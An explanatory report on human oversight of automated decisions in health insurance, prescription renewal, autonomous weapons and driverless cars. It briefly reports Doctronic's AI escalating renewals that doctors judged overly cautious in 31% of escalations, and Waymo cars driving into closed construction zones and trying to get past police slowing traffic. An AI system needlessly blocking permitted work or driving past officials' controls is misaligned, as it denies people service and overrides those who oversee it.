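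Suppose a patient breaks a hip and the hospital doctor requests 20 days in a nursing home. If the insurer's software wrongly rates the stay as unnecessary, a clinician has to agree before the insurer can refuse it. If the software wrongly approves the stay, nobody at the insurer has to review it, and the patient gets unnecessary care that other customers help pay for through their premiums.

It is reasonable to treat the two mistakes differently because the hospital doctor has already judged the stay necessary. An automatic approval matches that judgment, while an automatic refusal would override it. The rule also gives insurers a small reason to approve doubtful requests, since only refusals take up a clinician's time.

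The rule is weaker against waste and unnecessary treatment, and some unnecessary treatments, such as surgery, can do serious harm. It also does little about delay, because requests the software cannot approve must wait for a clinician. Most importantly, it relies on clinicians to examine the requests, and critics of Cigna disputed that its clinicians did so.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used a system called PxDx to check claims. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and flagged claims that did not match. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

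That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. If a proper review takes five minutes, that is enough for 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. Doctors may have opened some files, but hardly any of these patients can have had a proper review.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payments to doctors, and that it dealt with claims for treatment patients had already received, so nobody went without care. The last point is fair, but patients may still be billed for a test their insurer refuses to cover, and ProPublica found that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

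Cigna's doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, because no refusal went out without a signature. A law that requires only that a licensed doctor make the decision might not have stopped them. Washington's requirement to evaluate the patient's history would be much harder to satisfy in 1.2 seconds. Cigna also claimed that PxDx was not AI, and an insurer could argue that a law on "AI" alone leaves out a system that matches codes against a list. California's law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI.

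### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. The plaintiffs, who are Medicare Advantage patients and the estates of some who have died, allege that the companies used the tool's predictions to cut off care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. In their complaint, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, they say that patients who appealed against these refusals won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

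People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed is not the tool's error rate. Even so, if most appeals succeed, the first review was probably not very careful, and some people who did not appeal would presumably have won.

UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need. It says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the tool does not make them. Executives from UnitedHealth and Cigna also told a congressional committee that AI does not drive denials, according to PYMNTS.

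The judge held that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims but let them sue for breach of contract (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The contract claim depends partly on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which the plaintiffs say told members that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The dispute is therefore about how much a prediction can influence a coverage decision before the clinician is no longer the one deciding. The CJEU faced much the same question about SCHUFA's credit scores.

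Outsiders rarely have the evidence to answer this question. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows. No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs' account is true.

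### Software that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software outputs either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to retest in 12 months.

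The FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease, so it missed roughly one in eight people who needed a specialist. It correctly ruled out more than mild disease in about 90% of the others.

A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry. If the software wrongly finds no serious disease, nobody examines the patient again for a year unless the patient notices a problem. An automatic all-clear can therefore leave a disease untreated, whereas an insurer's automatic approval gives the patient what a doctor has requested.

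The case for accepting this risk is that many people with diabetes don't have the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend. For them, the alternative to a test that finds seven cases in eight may be no test. The FDA also knew the approximate error rates before it let the software work alone.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has taken a different approach with Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews existing prescriptions. In an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox, a state office can suspend certain rules for a company while the company tests an AI product. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of a 12-month pilot, which began in January.

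A patient proves their identity and photographs their medicine bottle. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can send a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines, but not controlled substances such as strong opioids. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

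The agreement reduces the doctors' role in stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

In the first stage, a person is in the loop. In the second, the review may still come in time to warn a patient who has just collected the wrong medicine. In the third, most patients would get a renewal that no doctor ever sees.

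Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes these stages differently, saying that the first covers 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would help explain why it has lasted so long. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although co-founder Matt Pavelle said that "the AI is still doing all the work". Yet Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which its software was not yet using. UnitedHealth, by contrast, defends itself by saying that its software does not decide.

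### What the first results show

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI escalated a case for clinical reasons, doctors considered the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest.

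Doctronic has publicly cited 97% as its rate of agreement with doctors. That is generous, because a case counts as agreement even if one doctor wanted to know more before approving it. The 91% figure is a better measure of what would change if the first reviewer were removed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

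In its three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such case among the first 250. Harm from a renewal may also take months to appear.

The pilot is much smaller than its founders expected. In January they told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. From January to September it received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the public radio station KUER. The founders' hope of saving doctors a lot of time is therefore still untested.

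### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment "for months or years".

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. This answered the board's concern about current patients. But the pilot is meant to test whether the state can remove that physician, so the answer would not hold in later stages.

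In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, family doctor Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list of medicines and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The American Medical Association likewise warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes".

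The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that agreement with doctors does not by itself show that the AI can safely work alone. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence about missed problems and medication errors before renewals become autonomous. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewers. If that bias is strong, a high agreement rate partly measures the doctors' willingness to follow the AI.

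The state's best reply is in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, in which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out that covering doctors in ordinary practices often work through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills based only on past prescription records. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If a doctor's signature is often a formality, removing it loses less than the medical board suggests, and some patients who would have run out of medicine will get it.

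But the memo concedes that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Missing test results matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot mostly deals with. The database Doctronic uses shows which medicines a patient collected, but not whether their kidneys have since begun to fail.

The office did not require access to full medical records, because that would exclude many patients without a regular doctor. It proposed instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor. It also wanted patients on blood thinners to answer extra questions and see a doctor regularly, and it wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed. By July the state had removed a drug for that condition.

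The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. The company's liability matters more as doctors withdraw, because an injured patient would no longer have an individual prescriber to sue.

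Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license AI medical services, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the medical profession's resistance to AI prescribing comes mainly from economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest here, as they did in California's insurance law, but that does not weaken Smith's example of the blood thinners.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

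Utah went further in September 2026, when it began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne to adults who have not had them before. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The app can choose only from approved treatments and does not cover severe acne, so a mistake should usually be less dangerous than one involving a blood thinner.

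The legal basis of both pilots is uncertain. Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but critics think the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state sandbox cannot waive federal law. The FDA told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and it has not moved to stop the pilots. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. The bill was still in committee when the institute described it.

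## Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike, although people often describe it as a human-in-the-loop rule. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person can exercise that judgment by choosing a target or by switching on a weapon that will choose its own.

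### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous. A drone told to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group. The directive prohibits neither kind of weapon, and its procedure for approving autonomous weapons would make little sense if a person had to approve every attack they made.

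The directive does not define "appropriate levels". The Arms Control Association noted this when the Pentagon revised the text, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had not changed since 2012 and had been central to the US position in UN talks. A flexible phrase suits the Pentagon because the same policy has to cover slow and fast weapons. The flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a particular weapon involves too little human judgement.

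The duties on design and testing are more specific. The armed services must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must show trained operators what the system will do, what they must do, and how to switch functions off. Lawyers must review the weapon under the law of war. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, these duties let a person step in but do not require a person to decide each case.

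Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or intended targets requires a new review. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The officials approve the weapon, as the FDA approved the software that detects eye disease, and do not have to approve each attack.

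Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do certain defensive weapons that fire on their own under an operator's supervision, if they defend a base, ship or vehicle and attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles, not people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber operations.

### What time allows a person to do

Suppose a drone films a parked lorry, and its software identifies the lorry as a rocket launcher. The drone can't attack until an operator approves the target. If the lorry stays where it is, the operator may have twenty minutes to compare the film with older images, look for civilians nearby and consult a lawyer. If the crew seem to be preparing to fire, the operator may have one minute. In both cases the drone won't attack if the operator does nothing, so the operator is in the loop.

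The directive sets no minimum time for this decision. If software produces a list of 80 targets and an officer has an hour to approve them, the officer has an average of 45 seconds for each. Cigna's doctors had less time for each claim, but they were not authorizing lethal force. Weapons that depend on the officer's selection are classed as semi-autonomous and so avoid the senior review, even though the officer may know little about a target beyond what the software has supplied.

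In automatic mode, a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles unless an operator stops it. If the ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. An attentive operator could use that time to check that the system is tracking a missile and not an airliner. If ten missiles arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each and can realistically do little more than stop the whole system if it seems to be malfunctioning.

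Requiring a person to approve each shot would be dangerous here, because a moment's hesitation could sink the ship. It is more useful to have the captain decide beforehand whether to turn on automatic mode. A captain under attack in open sea has good reason to turn it on, but might wait if the ship is near a busy civilian air route. The operator who then watches the gun is on the loop, although the directive still counts the gun as an autonomous weapon.

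The third weapon is a drone that flies 100 kilometres into enemy territory, searches an area for air-defence radars and attacks any it finds. If the enemy jams its radio link, nobody can call it back. The commander has to make every judgement before launch, when there may be hours to study the area and decide how long the drone should search. Those judgements can become outdated. If medics set up a field hospital beside a radar ninety minutes into a two-hour search, the commander may know but be unable to stop the attack. A shorter search or a smaller area would reduce this risk, but the drone would find fewer radars.

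Once this drone has launched, no person is in the loop for its individual attacks. The directive permits the drone if the three officials approve it or the Deputy Secretary waives their review.

### The overdue revision

The Pentagon is revising the directive again. President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua that relies on the Washington Post. By late September the government had not published a replacement for the 2023 version, so it is not known whether the Pentagon will keep the phrase about human judgement or the senior review.

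Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. In early December, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command does not change what the directive requires, but it could make the waiver and the exemptions matter more.

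### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow the military to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

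In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military lawfully uses a product.

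Anthropic and the Pentagon may have sounded closer than they were. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone is in some sense involved in its attacks, but the drone selects its targets alone, which is what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should set the rules for weapons. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit on autonomy because neither US policy nor any treaty requires a person to approve each strike.

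OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The company published a clause that bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause is narrower than it might appear, because Directive 3000.09 often does not require a person to control the individual attack. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, which would make them harder to run on board a weapon.

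### What the UN experts agreed on

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Since 2024, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

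The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to achieve this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out on its own. They were also to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it could deactivate or destroy itself. The commander of the radar-hunting drone could meet most of these conditions before launch.

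According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The phrase "context-appropriate" allows for control beforehand. On 4 September 2026, Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase, a United Nations transcript shows.

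In the same transcript, the chair explains that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A formation that the attackers have identified themselves counts as a specific group of targets, but a category of objects from which the machine chooses does not. The Pentagon draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The ship's gun would apparently be covered even while its crew operated it manually, because it can fire on its own.

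The experts adopted their report by consensus that evening, after the United States and Russia secured large cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relies on the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day. They removed the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that their users take ethics into account, as well as a provision that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

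That last provision was the closest the draft came to requiring a human in the loop. It would have been impractical for the ship's gun under attack by ten missiles, but the officer with 80 targets could have complied if given more time. Negotiators could have made an exception for missile defence and kept the rule for everything else. The final report still requires human judgement and control, but leaves states much more freedom to decide when a person exercises them.

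### Who wants a treaty

The experts' report was not binding, and in November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war with human decisions in mind, not automated targeting. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, according to the United Nations record *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

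The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would still allow the ship's gun and probably some radar-hunting drones. It would be easier to apply than a general duty of "appropriate" judgement, because it depends on what the weapon attacks, not on how carefully someone thought beforehand.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, accepts that human control is important, and wants each state to choose the form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. A weapon that recognises its target accurately may hit fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier would. But this argument depends on the weapon being reliable, and Russia had just helped to delete the reliability requirement.

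The United States prefers voluntary norms. Tan points out that several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's own directive, which makes the US position harder to explain on safety grounds. A likely reason for it is that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its directive at will, but could not do so with a treaty. Turkey also opposes a binding instrument. China was noncommittal in September, welcoming the experts' report and hoping for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

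### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, a clear majority at the November conference initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters kept weakening the plan to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the final morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

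The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The critics' assessment seems more accurate, because Russia or the United States could block a protocol in 2028 just as easily as in 2026.

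Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter, since its opponents would have no veto. But it would not bind states that refused to join, and these would probably include some of the countries with the most advanced weapons.

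### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have accepted a human role more clearly for nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement included no means of verification, but both governments put it in their published accounts of the meeting.

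It was also fairly easy to accept. Neither leader has much reason to want software that could start a nuclear war without them, whereas a navy has a strong reason to want a gun that fires on its own. Leaders also usually have more time to decide than a ship's crew does. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, although a president may have only a few minutes left once officers have detected and assessed the attack.

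The understanding covers the decision itself but does not mention the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported a hundred incoming missiles, the president would still be in the loop but might have little chance to discover the mistake. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to both "informing" and carrying out the president's decisions.

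Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without specifying military decisions.

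Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding but is much less precise. The United States would have to change how it defends its ships if being "involved" means approving each strike, but neither country would have to change anything if switching on the weapon is enough. Without an agreed text, either government can choose the reading it prefers.

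## Driverless cars

California lets Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carry passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. No person approves what the car does at a junction. Instead, the state licenses the company, collects data on how its cars perform, and can withdraw permission for some or all of its driving. In November 2026 the state withdrew Waymo's permission for freeways.

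### From a driver who takes over to no driver

The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation in levels. At level 3, the car drives itself, but someone in the driver's seat must take over when alerted. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains its rules for putting these cars into service, calls this person a "fallback-ready user". A level 4 car must be able to drive without such a person, but only under the conditions it was built for, such as certain roads, areas or weather. If it can't continue the trip, it must bring itself to a stable stop. A level 5 car would have no such limits on where or when it could drive.

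Level 3 keeps a human as the last safeguard, but people who monitor machines tend to lose attention, and a driver who has done nothing for forty minutes may be slow to take the wheel. Level 4 avoids this problem by removing the driver, so the manufacturer has to show that the car can handle its own failures. Few companies have got that far. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and only six have a permit to test without one.

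### Why nobody can approve each manoeuvre

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or about 13 metres a second, and a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop. If a remote worker had to approve the braking, they would have about 0.8 seconds to receive the video, notice the child and respond.

A driverless car can't wait for a person's approval the way a loan application can. On a freeway it travels about 29 metres every second, and stopping in a traffic lane to wait for an answer may be more dangerous than either option awaiting approval. A person could respond in time only by watching that one car continuously, which would in effect make them its driver.

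### What remote staff can do

The California DMV distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants in its testing rules. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant, who does not drive, can give the car information or advice, set it a new goal, or tell it to stop safely when it encounters a situation it cannot manage.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the assistant is in the loop if the car waits for an answer, for example at a junction where a fallen tree blocks its lane. For the rest of the trip, the assistant is at most on the loop. This arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not request help with it.

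Since July 2026 California has also required companies to certify that remote staff will answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds and can immobilise the car or have it moved. If officials declare an area off limits, for instance because of a fire, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. These rules let a person intervene in emergencies that last for minutes, but not fast enough to prevent a collision that takes two seconds.

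### What California requires instead

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy lorries 500,000.

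The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must cover equipment failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used. The company must describe how its evidence supports the argument but does not have to submit all the evidence. The DMV can consult outside experts and ask for more information.

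The department must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The department has wide discretion because the rules do not define this phrase and leave the judgment to the department. The standard also doesn't refer to human drivers, so a company need not prove that its cars drive more safely than people do.

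A permit covers particular conditions. The company needs a new approval, usually after another 25,000 test miles, before its cars can use a different type of road, enter a new area or go more than 15 miles an hour faster. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's area well beyond San Francisco, San Jose and Los Angeles (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Before it could open in San Diego, Waymo also needed consent from the Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a company may charge fares. The commission approved one Waymo filing on 14 August, almost seven months after the company submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

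Once the cars are in service, the company must report crashes. Every quarter, it must also report its mileage and each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to retrieve or drive it. The car must store its sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. If a police officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law, the officer can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considered the driving dangerous.

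The DMV used to require companies testing cars to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the automated mode was switched off. It dropped the requirement because the count included routine and precautionary interventions, which made it a poor measure of safety. A company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers intervened too late. Companies now report the system failures that forced a test driver to take over.

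If something goes wrong, the DMV can suspend the permit or restrict the fleet's size, hours, area or type of road. It can also require a test driver or support worker to be in the car. California can therefore require a person in the car after a company's system has performed badly, whereas most of the laws on hiring or credit require a person to be involved from the start.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

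Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is similar in design but more explicit about who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle still needs someone who can take over, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge and largely protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives in self-driving mode. If the vehicle doesn't need such a person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

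The government can fine the company and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, and a company that withholds or falsifies safety information can commit a crime. Unlike California, Britain wrote a human baseline into the law, which requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act depends on detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

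### Waymo's 82% figure

Waymo has the largest body of evidence about driverless cars. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

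Waymo researchers explained the method in an earlier peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and counted crashes regardless of who caused them. For human drivers, they used police records of crashes in the same cities, on the kinds of street where Waymo operated. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drove most, because a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

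The comparison needs a large correction because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never call the police. The federal regulator estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo's researchers raise the human figure to account for them. If the 82% figure includes this correction, it would be about 74% without it, so the correction alone can't explain the result.

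The best outside check uses insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The gap remained large when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with human-driven cars of recent models. Waymo staff took part in that study too, so the research team was not independent, although the data on human drivers were.

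The human baseline also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating that average is a benefit, since those people are on the road, but it is a lower standard than Britain's, which is a careful and competent driver. 270 million miles is still too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

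This evidence is of little use for judging freeway driving. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and stopped them for two months the following May, so most of its miles must have been on ordinary streets. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, which is what led to the freeway ban.

### The freeway ban

On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who said the car drove through cones and sped away from the police, and who "felt utterly helpless". Waymo paused its freeway service that month. Its federal recall report, filed in June, described more than a dozen such incursions, according to Potter. The recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, and the remedy was a software update to help them better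 recognise and avoid roadworks (Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026)). By the end of July the cars were returning to freeways (Holt (2026), *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

The fix lasted about fourteen weeks, until three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

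On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applies to Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department found an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if driving continues while officials investigate. It could therefore act before anyone was hurt. Waymo can ask for a hearing, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

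Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its rides on city streets continued. Waymo stressed that there had been no collisions or injuries on Highway 101, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

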